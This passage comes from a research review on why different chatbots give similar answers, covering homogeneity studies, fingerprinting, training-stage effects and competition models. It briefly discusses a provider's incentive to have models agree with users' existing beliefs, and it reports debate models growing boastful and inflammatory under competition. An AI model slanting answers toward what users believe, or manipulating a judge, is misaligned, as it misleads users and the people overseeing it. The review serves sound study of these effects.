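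The benefits of personalization also depend on users judging a model by how well their decisions turn out. If users prefer a model that agrees with them, a provider can use what it knows about each user to give them the answer they already believe.

### News outlets that agree with their readers

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) explains why newspapers have a similar incentive to slant their reports toward their readers' beliefs, even if they have no political aims and their readers want the truth. Readers who are unsure how good a newspaper is will reasonably think better of it when its reports fit what they already believe.

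Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true. She thinks an outlet is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or ordinary (right 90% of the time). If she assumes the outlet reports honestly, a report that the claim is true raises her estimate that the outlet is excellent from 50% to 52%, and a report that the claim is false lowers it to 43%.

Now suppose the outlet is ordinary and its evidence suggests that the claim is false. Given that such claims are usually true, it should think this one is 69% likely to be false. But it will have a better reputation if it reports that the claim is true. It has the same incentive as the forecaster who moved her inflation forecast toward the common expectation to look well informed.

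The incentive reverses if the reader later learns the truth. A wrong report would then prove that the outlet was ordinary, while a correct one would raise her estimate to 53%. The outlet can expect an estimate of 36% if it reports that the claim is false, but only 16% if it reports that the claim is true. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict less slant where readers soon get independent evidence. For chatbots, this suggests less slant on code, which a user can run, than on the causes of a war or the risks of a diet.

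Gentzkow and Shapiro also find that competition can reduce slant, but for a different reason than in the models of Collina and colleagues. Each additional outlet makes it more likely that someone will report the truth and expose the others, so each has more to lose from a false report. The outlets do not need opposite aims, but they do need different owners, because a single owner could keep them from contradicting each other.

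Debate, a proposal for AI safety, relies on a similar effect. Two models argue in front of a human judge, each trying only to win. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* describes the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". El and Zou's models never faced a reply. But the chance to reply does not guarantee honesty, since the models in *The Hunger Game Debate* became more boastful and inflammatory when they were told they were competing.

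A user who asks two chatbots the same question can check each answer against the other. If one is wrong and the other is right, the disagreement is a warning. If both give the answer the user expected, or make the same mistake, the comparison only makes the user more confident in that answer.

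## How alike the answers of different models are

A second chatbot's agreement should reassure a user less if chatbots often agree anyway. Researchers measure this agreement in three ways. Without a baseline for comparison, each can make models look more alike than they are.

### Three measures and their baselines

Exact matching is the simplest measure, and it works for very short answers. If two models give an answer r with probabilities p(r) and q(r), the chance that they match is

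agreement rate = Σ p(r) · q(r), summed over all answers r

Suppose that when asked for a tree, one model names "oak" 90% of the time and "birch" 10%, and another names "oak" 80% of the time and "maple" 20%. Their answers match 72% of the time. Whether that is high depends on the question, since two fair coins match half the time, and two people asked for a tool may well both say "hammer".

Longer answers rarely match word for word, so researchers compare the lists of numbers that embedding models produce from them. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It depends on topic, language and tone as well as ideas. Two answers to the same question share most of these, so their similarity is well above 0 even when they disagree.

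The third method is to have a person or model label the main idea of each answer, then count the distinct labels. This comes closest to what people mean by "the same answer", but the labeler has to decide whether a river and a tide are one idea or two. The count also means little unless we know how many ideas a group of people would have had.

### The evidence for a hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models and describe the results for 25 in detail. Each model answered each question 50 times, at settings that should have allowed plenty of variety.

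A single model's answers varied little. In 79% of cases, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with GPT-4o. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Some of the overlap was word for word. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different developers, also shared whole phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case.

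The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. According to Jiang and colleagues, the 1,250 answers from 25 models formed two main clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

The 50 most similar answers to each question came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. Answers were only slightly less similar when a question had more possible answers. The average similarity was 0.80 for questions that at least one human rater thought had over 20 reasonable answers, and 0.84 for the others.

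Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the programs that grade answers account for differences in people's tastes. They collected ratings from 25 people for each of 750 answers, and preferences from 25 people for each of 500 pairs of answers. People often disagreed. They compared the ratings with scores from six reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 ordinary language models, which scored each answer by the probability they assigned to it. All three kinds of score matched the average human rating less closely when people disagreed or when the answers were about equally good.

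This matters for training because a reward model that scores one of two equally popular answers higher will push a model toward it. But some of the drop is expected, because when answers have nearly the same average rating, the remaining differences are largely chance and no judge can predict them well. A fairer standard would be how well half of the human raters predict the other half's ratings of the same answers.

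### The evidence against it

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object mainly to using answers to unrelated questions as the baseline. Those answers share neither topic nor vocabulary, so any two sensible answers to the same question look similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to know how similar two answers to the same question are when they express different ideas, such as a metaphor calling time a river and another calling it a thief.

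They measured this using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models. Among pairs of answers that a language model labeled as having different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70, and 20% of pairs were above 0.8. When a clustering program sorted the answers instead, the median was 0.72, and 32% were above 0.8. A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

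In one of their tests, Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8, two to three times as many, so some of the effect remains. But the averages for different models range from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is almost exactly the baseline for different ideas. The remaining evidence therefore supports repetition within one model better than likeness between models. It also shows only that some ideas recur, as they would in any group of people.

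The time metaphors were even more concentrated than the original description suggests, with one dominant cluster instead of two. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models and had a language model label what each compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of these and in 90.2% of the 2,150 original answers available to them. Weaving, described as the second cluster, appeared in only 3.3% of the originals, less often than the thief at 4.5%. There were many other comparisons, each of them rare.

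Some models answered with several metaphors. Of the 617 new answers that gave only one, 85% used the river metaphor, so two picked at random would both use it about 72% of the time. Time as a topic also favors the hivemind claim, since answers about it were among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Like the similarity scores, the finding about the 50 most similar answers is hard to interpret because nobody knows what the result would be for 25 people. If the models were completely interchangeable, those 50 answers would come from about 22 of the 25 models. They actually came from eight, which is closer to one than to 22.

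The two groups also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues tried a way of choosing words at random meant to increase variety, found that answers were still very similar, and concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this method may never have increased variety. They instead tried five new wordings of the request, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images, and all five made the embeddings more varied. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labeler could classify.

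However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of answers the labeler could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure whether the new metaphors were good.

Jiang and colleagues showed that a model asked the same open question many times gives very similar answers. The new models behaved the same way, with an average similarity of 0.805. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the published scores cannot be used to tell how much of this similarity is repetition of ideas, and that a simple change of prompt can make the answers less concentrated. Neither group measured how varied people's answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some human answers to three prompts, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them. People might also favor the river, since it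 is one of the oldest human metaphors for time.

### One word at a time

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asks models for a single word, with prompts such as "Name a tree," so that answers can be checked for a match without embeddings. The newest version, from October 2026, ran 96 prompts eight times each on 105 models. The first two versions covered 44 models and 31 prompts.

When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. When asked for a tree, they chose "oak" 95% of the time, and they chose "hammer" equally often when asked for a tool. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58%. The models agreed least on virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", made up only 23%.

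Models still agree when they are not limited to one word. When Parikh dropped that instruction, "oak" still came first in 95% of the answers. Names are an exception. Models that must name a painter in one word favor Picasso, while those free to write more favor Vincent van Gogh. Models also agree more than word frequency would predict. The top answer averaged 63%, but it would have averaged 12% if models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text.

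Models that avoid the favorite tend to agree on the second choice. When asked for a condiment, models mostly answer "ketchup", and 91% of the other answers are "mustard". Asking for something unusual leads to a new favorite. The group of 44 models named four different fruits when asked for a fruit and 12 when asked for an unusual one, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers to the second request.

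### How people compare

Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 of the categories, because psychologists had recorded the first example that American students gave of each. On average, 69% of models gave the most common answer among models, and 36% of people gave the most common answer among people. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31% of people named an oak first, so two people picked at random would both name an oak about 10% of the time, compared with about 90% for two models.

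The comparison is rough because the students, tested around 2004, had to list as many examples as they could, while each model gave one word. Pooling eight answers from each model also mixes repetition with agreement. But when Parikh gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with complete human data, the top answer still accounted for 75% of the models and 34% of the people. The main exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers.

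Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, provide a human baseline for longer answers. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from a collection in which about three volunteers had answered each prompt, and had 23 open models answer each one 50 times. They used the same embedding model as the two earlier studies, which allows a loose comparison:

| Pair of answers | Typical similarity | Study |
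|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, two people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, models' answers with different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, two different models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, same model twice | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, which the models handle poorly. Some of the smallest models wrote gibberish in languages other than English, which lowers the similarity score. Asking a second model gives more variety than asking the first one again.

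In the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, people's answers were further apart than even the models' answers that had different ideas. The prompts were different, so this is only a hint that models share a style as well as ideas.

The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the volunteers' 585, and this difference in length may have affected the comparison. For answers from the same model, Davey and colleagues checked this by cutting every answer to 500 characters, and the gap between models and people hardly changed. They did not repeat the check for different models, where the gap is less than half as large (0.09 compared with 0.20). I would be more confident in the result for different models if they had. Still, that result and the one-word answers together make it likely that models' answers really are more alike than people's, at least on the kinds of question tested.

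### What deliberate matching looks like

In all of these studies, models gave similar answers without any reason to do so. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared this with what happens when models try to match. They asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a color or a positive number. One version of the request asked only for a valid answer. Another offered a reward for giving the same answer as a partner, and a third offered a reward for giving a different one. The models' partners were copies of themselves. The agreement rates were:

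| Request | Two people | Two copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Name any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% |

Pairs of different models agreed 36% of the time on the plain request, still well above the human rate. The rewards also changed how often different models agreed, but by less.

Models that try to match answers leave their usual choices for ones that stand out. The number 1 made up 5.8% of the numbers given under the plain request, but 78.8% when models tried to match. The letter "e" rose from the fifth most common letter answer to half of all letter answers, probably because it is the most common letter in English. A researcher who saw only the final answers could not tell deliberate matching from ordinary similarity without the plain request as a baseline.

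The models varied widely around these averages. Gemma 3 27B's answers matched each other 92% or 93% of the time regardless of the reward, so strategy does not explain this agreement. Three of the 16 models matched less often when they tried to match, including Claude Sonnet 4, which fell from 89% to 79%.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, also found that much of the agreement between models arises without any attempt to coordinate. They gave models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models agreed more than people did when the task was only to pick an option. Their advantage shrank when the task was to coordinate, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. The models did worst where people relied on shared culture to find the obvious answer.

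Matching is harder still for models from different companies. In the blog post *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tried to match one another's answers to 75 prompts. All five answered 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and "pond" when asked for a minor lake. But GPT-5, the best of them, matched only 1.84 of its four partners on average, and the agreement rate across all pairs was 43%. The post reports no results for the same prompts without the instruction to match, so we don't know how much the instruction increased agreement.

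The models' difficulty in giving different answers is more relevant to producers who lose customers by repeating each other. When trying to answer differently, two people gave the same answer 4% of the time and two copies of a model did so 27% of the time, even though the models often reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure. The models did better when Ballestero and colleagues told them to list many valid answers and choose one at random.

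### Telling models apart

Models differ enough that it is fairly easy to tell which one wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on answers from several models to the same prompts. Bruckner (2026) reports in *One Token Is Enough* that the classifier picked the right model out of five 97% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It also worked on kinds of prompt it had not seen in training. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) lists word choice, formatting and meaning among the clues.

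In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) could distinguish even adapted versions of the same base model by their texts. Accuracy fell when they altered the texts' surface features and wording, but a substantial signal remained.

Bruckner asked 165 models for single-word answers, such as a random number, a favorite color or the result of a coin flip. He asked in four languages and repeated most questions 30 times. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47, Llama 3.3 favored 53, and GPT-4o mostly answered 37, 42 or 57.

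Bruckner compared the models' answers with a measure that is 0 when two sets contain the same answers in the same proportions and 1 when they have no answers in common. Two halves of one model's answers typically differed by 0.075, and answers from different models by 0.489. The model whose answers were most similar to a given model's came from the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Raghavan's Scattergories answers also grouped clearly by model, whatever the prompt.

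One of Bruckner's results suggests that a list of models can overstate the number of independent competitors. The answers of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, were about as similar to those of one of the open Qwen models as two halves of a single model's answers usually are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation.

### Alike and distinct at once

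These results don't contradict the census, which measures how often models give the same answer. A classifier can use any difference that helps tell models apart, however rare or trivial, and can combine many small clues.

Suppose two models both give the same common answer to every question 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, each gives a rare answer that the other never gives. They match on about 90% of questions, and a single answer reveals which model gave it only 5% of the time. But over 100 questions, each model has a 99.4% chance of giving at least one rare answer, which is enough to identify it. Someone who guessed whenever there was no rare answer would be wrong only about three times in a thousand. A long text contains hundreds of small choices of word and format, each of which could identify the model in the same way.

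Real models show the same pattern. In the new collection of time metaphors, most of the answers that listed several comparisons came from five of the 15 models. This habit would help to identify those models, even though the river was the dominant metaphor overall. Parikh scored each model by how surprising its answers were, given the other models' answers. The typical answer from Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, had a probability of about one half among the other models' answers. For Phi-4, the least conventional, the probability was about one in 39. Claude Fable 5 was closer to the conventional end, but it named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit eight times out of eight.

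Related models also tend to share rare answers. No single pair of models in the census shared more of them than their general habits would predict, but related models taken together did. For 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar rare answers was a related one, whereas Parikh would have expected about 43.

The kind of difference between two chatbots matters to a user. If one writes in bullet points and the other in paragraphs, a classifier will easily tell them apart, but the user gets only one suggestion if both recommend the same restaurant.

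## What makes the answers alike, and whether competition has a part in it

Two chatbots that recommend the same restaurant may have bunched together like Hotelling's sellers. But they may also have learned from the same reviews, trained on the judgments of people with similar tastes, or guessed what most people who ask would like. In those three cases, a provider would give the same answers if it had no rivals. Under competition, its answers depend on what its rivals offer. The explanations therefore make different predictions:

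| Explanation | When answers become alike | What existing providers do when a rival enters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on similar text | Before anyone judges the answers | Nothing |
| Judges who favor familiar text | During training on people's preferences | Nothing |
| Vague requests | Whenever users leave out details | Nothing |
| Competition for users | As providers adjust to each other | Move toward the newcomer or away from it |

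More than one of these explanations can be true at once.

### Likeness before preference training

Developers build chatbots in stages. Pretraining produces a base model that can continue text of every kind. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests and answers, and preference training then uses pairs of answers, one of which a judge preferred. Some developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

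Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, compared these stages in four models from Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, two open families with a published copy from each stage. They used 100 of the open-ended questions that Jiang and colleagues collected, with 50 answers to each. After instruction tuning, the average similarity of a model's answers was already above 0.7 for most questions, and the later stages raised it only modestly. Nearly the same questions had the most uniform answers at every stage.

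A similarity of 0.7 is weak evidence of repeated ideas, because Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same value for answers with different ideas. The small change in similarity between stages is more informative, and suggests that most of the similarity arises before any judge compares two answers.

Instruction tuning might create this similarity, or it might expose preferences that the base model already has. To test this, Fortier and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, then asked it for metaphors about five other topics. For four of the five, the model clearly favored one comparison that appeared in none of the 30 training metaphors.

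They next added one metaphor for each of the five topics. When the metaphor used the model's most common comparison, the share of answers making that comparison rose to between 48% and 92%. When it used the sixth most common comparison, the share was between 1% and 12%. A metaphor comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and 48% of the answers still called time a river.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their results limit this conclusion, because the model learned an implausible metaphor about time after training on five to seven copies of it. Commercial instruction data can contain millions of examples, so an idea could easily appear that often.

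The base models also repeated one metaphor when the prompt sounded like a chatbot, though not all of them repeated the same one. When Llama's base model completed a sentence about time, its comparisons varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help," as a chatbot might, 87% of its answers called time a river. With the same prompt, the base models of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 called time a thief in 85% and 76% of their answers.

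This is good evidence that a model repeats itself at least partly because of pretraining. It explains less about why different models give the same answer. Finished chatbots overwhelmingly choose the river, so if these base models are typical, something after pretraining must have made the answers more alike. But a base model's most common answer may change with the prompt, and the experiment covered only five topics.

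### How much depends on the training data

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) included the base model in their comparison. They gave 15 tasks to three versions of OLMo 3 7B and measured how much each version's answers varied in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
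|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Preference training removed far more variety from the Instruct version than from the Think version. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data used in earlier training. The Think version learned from the answers of only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and had little variety left when preference training began. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models.

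Training removes wrong answers, so some of the loss of variety was desirable. Karouzos and colleagues found that narrowing among correct answers made up only 38% of the loss on one set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following instructions.

Chatbots may also agree because some developers train their models on rivals' answers. A model trained this way will probably copy some of the rival model's habits, even if its developer is not trying to attract the rival's users.

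Pretraining also cannot explain likeness simply by making models repeat what is common in their data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write 20,000 stories. Half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character named Elias. The name is rare everywhere else they looked:

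| Text | "Elias" per million words |
|---|---|
| The models' stories | 2,428 |
| Contemporary novels | 2.7 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's later training data | 52.7 |

Hamilton and Mimno picked out 11 words typical of these stories. At least one appeared in 3% of the stories in OLMo 3's instruction data, 8% in its preference data and 11% in its reinforcement learning data. Later training therefore seems to have magnified a rare pattern. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult material, which leaves harmless stories about lighthouse keepers. They did not test this or check whether the base model already favors lighthouses when it writes as an assistant.

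### Judges who favor familiar text

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it makes models repetitive. They assume that a judge's reward for an answer is

reward = true quality + α · log(probability of the answer under the base model)

If α is positive, an answer that the base model finds more likely gets a higher reward than an equally good but unusual one.

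Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a collection in which people rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. However, the more probable answer may also have been clearer or better organized, even though both were rated equally correct.

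Standard preference training turns this bias into repetition. Among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

(base model's probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here β measures how strongly training keeps the model close to its base version. Suppose a base model calls time a river 50% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 20%. If γ is 3, the trained model gives these answers 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. Training exaggerates the judges' preference for the river, which may be only slight.

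Typicality bias can explain why a model repeats itself, but it makes different models agree more only if their base models already share a favorite answer. Two models that both start with the river at 50%, the thief at 30% and a third answer at 20% agree 38% of the time before training and 64% afterward. If the second model instead starts with the river at 30% and the thief at 50%, training lowers their agreement from 34% to 27%.

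The evidence on how much preference training contributes is mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 on poems and found that a diversity score fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Preference training roughly halved the remaining diversity, but instruction tuning had already removed more. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured the share of questions for which all ten of a model's answers fell into one group. In Zephyr, this share rose from 1.5% to 4.0% with preference training, but in a smaller Tülu 3 model it was only 0.5% even after preference training. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) reports that further preference training of a Llama model did not reduce the number of meaningfully different answers and sometimes raised it.

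Some of the variety also survives preference training, though asking for one answer at a time doesn't show it. When Zhang and colleagues asked the preference-trained Tülu model for several answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer, its answers had about two thirds of the base model's variety.

A developer with no rivals would get the same result from the same judges, so a loss of variety at this stage is not evidence of competition between providers.

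### Requests that leave out details

A person who asks an assistant to write an email to a colleague rarely says how formal or long it should be. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies when the assistant should ask about such details and when it should guess.

Suppose an email involves three yes-or-no choices of style. Ninety percent of users want "yes" on all three, and the rest want "no" on all three. Answering a question bothers a user as much as one wrong choice. If the assistant always guesses "yes", it makes 0.3 wrong choices per user on average, so it does best never to ask, and a tenth of users get an email with all three choices wrong. With 30 such choices, guessing would lead to three wrong choices per user on average, so asking one question would be worthwhile.

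An assistant that guesses this way gives everyone the same answer, so if 60% of users want something, all of them get it. Even when Park and colleagues gave extra weight to the worst-off users, the best response to a given set of facts about the user was still one fixed answer, though it might combine the tastes of both groups.

Asking more questions helps people with unusual tastes. Park and colleagues tested this with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The assistant had to guess which two kinds each person ranked highest. When each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess, four questions were best for the average person. As more weight was given to reducing inequality, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten.

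This explanation predicts that more detailed requests produce less similar answers. The experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues are consistent with this, since more specific prompts made the most common idea less dominant. But majority taste probably doesn't explain the lighthouse stories, because most people who ask for a story would have to want one about a keeper named Elias. Park and colleagues also assume that the assistant knows what users want, while a real model may have learned the tastes of a much smaller group of raters.

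### Providers that move away from rivals or toward them

Political slant is one of the few traits that researchers have measured across many providers. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-play on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged −7.8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and its scores varied far more than most other models'.

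Under Hotelling's argument, two competing providers would both position themselves at the median user. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with American survey respondents and found that the median voter is to the right of the typical model on most issues. If users had the same views as voters and chose chatbots based on the chatbots' politics, providers would have an opening on the right, and Grok might be the provider that took it. Neither condition is established, and most people probably choose a chatbot for other reasons, which would leave providers with little incentive to move toward the median voter.

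xAI does seem to have made Grok different on purpose. According to the essay *Differentiation and personality in AI models*, early testers found Grok left of center and close to ChatGPT. Elon Musk said that xAI would change this, and Grok's answers then moved in step with his own posts. This suggests a deliberate move away from rivals, but toward the owner's views, which need not be where unserved users are. The instructions xAI gave Grok 4 do not ask for a conservative slant. As reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), they let the model ignore demands for a partisan reply and look for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead.

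Anthropic trains its model Claude on a written constitution, which describes the values and character it wants the model to have. The essay calls this another deliberate difference, and argues that both companies first made these choices for cultural reasons and not to win a market. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a company differs out of conviction or to attract users. The essay also says that Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools "feel like siblings." Similar tools with different characters fit Irmen and Thisse's prediction of one clear difference, but this evidence is one writer's impression.

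Later versions of Grok changed again. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) asked about abortion in conversations where users revealed their politics. In February 2026, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first question. In July, Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of strongly liberal users. Its answers still shifted toward the views of conservative users, but no longer toward those of liberal users. The audit does not establish why Grok changed. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' measured politics differed between languages and could change substantially between versions, but it also could not separate the effects of providers' decisions from those of differences in training data.

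Raman and colleagues found that developers caught up in their weaker categories. The developers may have been moving toward their rivals, but this could also happen without any rivalry, because the first improvements in a neglected skill are often the easiest.

### Choosing which groups to please

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Active Alignment*, model competition over whose views to express. Language models run social media accounts, and each chooses how much weight to give the views of several groups of people. A model's payoff is

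payoff = A · (average size of the groups it favors) − I · (conflict between groups' views) − D · (overlap with the other models)

The weights A, I and D depend on what the platform rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that, apart from a few exceptional values of A, I and D, there is at most one equilibrium in which every model gives some weight to every group. In that equilibrium, all the models weight the groups identically, even though each does worse by resembling the others.

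Suppose five models choose between a group with 70% of the people and one with 30%. With only two groups, the conflict term is the same whatever a model chooses, and the weight on the larger group works out as

0.5 + 0.2 · A / (4D)

If A and D are equal, every model gives the larger group 55% of the weight and the smaller one 45%. If A is eight times D, the split is 90% to 10%, and if it is ten times D, the smaller group gets nothing. Wang and colleagues call it "political exclusion" when a group's weight falls below 5%.

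They calculated equilibria for many values of A, I and D, using models trained on text from different political, regional and personality groups. Groups whose views conflicted most with the others' were often neglected, even when large. In one dataset, the most common personality trait, neuroticism, got almost no weight when the penalty for conflict was high. In another case, rewarding models for being different largely removed the neglect.

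The calculations show how incentives could lead every model to neglect the same group, but they did not involve language models choosing which group to please. The result about conflicting views also depends partly on the formula. If a model's answers entirely match the views of one unusual group, they never contradict each other, but the formula still penalizes the model because that group disagrees with the others.

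The focus on identical models also leaves out other equilibria. In the example with A equal to D, there is another equilibrium in which three models put all their weight on the larger group and two put all theirs on the smaller one. All five then earn more than when they choose the same mixture. Wang and colleagues concentrate on equilibria without zero weights because a zero weight means that a model ignores some group. In this equilibrium, however, each group still has models that favor it.

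In the identical equilibrium, all models draw their answers from the same mixture, so two answers from one model should differ as much as answers from two models. But Davey and colleagues found that real chatbots' answers are clearly more alike when they come from the same model.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

Researchers have compared the variety in models' answers before and after preference training. In most of these comparisons, much of the loss of variety happened before preference training, which counts against preference judges as the main cause. But the studies measured how much each model repeats itself. Explaining why different companies' models agree would require comparing those models with each other after every training stage. Companies rarely release the intermediate versions, so this may be possible only for open models.

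A more direct test of competition would collect answers from existing models before and after a rival launches, and compare questions on which the newcomer competes strongly with questions on which it doesn't. None of the studies described here has done this. The comparison of Grok versions comes closest, but it was not tied to a rival's entry. Researchers would have to save the answers in advance, because older models can become unavailable, as Grok 3 has.

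They would also need to know which differences matter to users, which *Demand for LLMs* (2025) lists as an open question. And they would need many answers. In *Information Games*, Gawronsky and Huang (2026) tried to detect changes in ordinary companies' positions from financial news. In their simulations, the true effect was always positive, but realistic samples of articles gave a clear positive estimate only 53% of the time.

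If existing models became more like the newcomer, it might be because their developers had trained on its answers. Copying would be a harder way to explain a move away from the newcomer, especially if the models moved away only where they competed with it for the same users.

The remaining test is whether the distribution of answers follows the distribution of demand. Suppose 60% of users want one answer and 40% want another. The formula from Frongillo and colleagues predicts that five competing providers would each give the popular answer about 64% of the time. An assistant that always guesses the majority taste would give it every time, and strong typicality bias would have a similar effect if the popular answer is also the familiar one. The comparison of models with voters partly tests this, but voters are not the same people as chatbot users. A full test would ask a representative group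 of users which answer they want and then collect many answers from each major provider.

With five providers, the competition explanation also predicts a single answer when at least 80% of users want the same thing, so only questions that divide users more evenly can distinguish these explanations.
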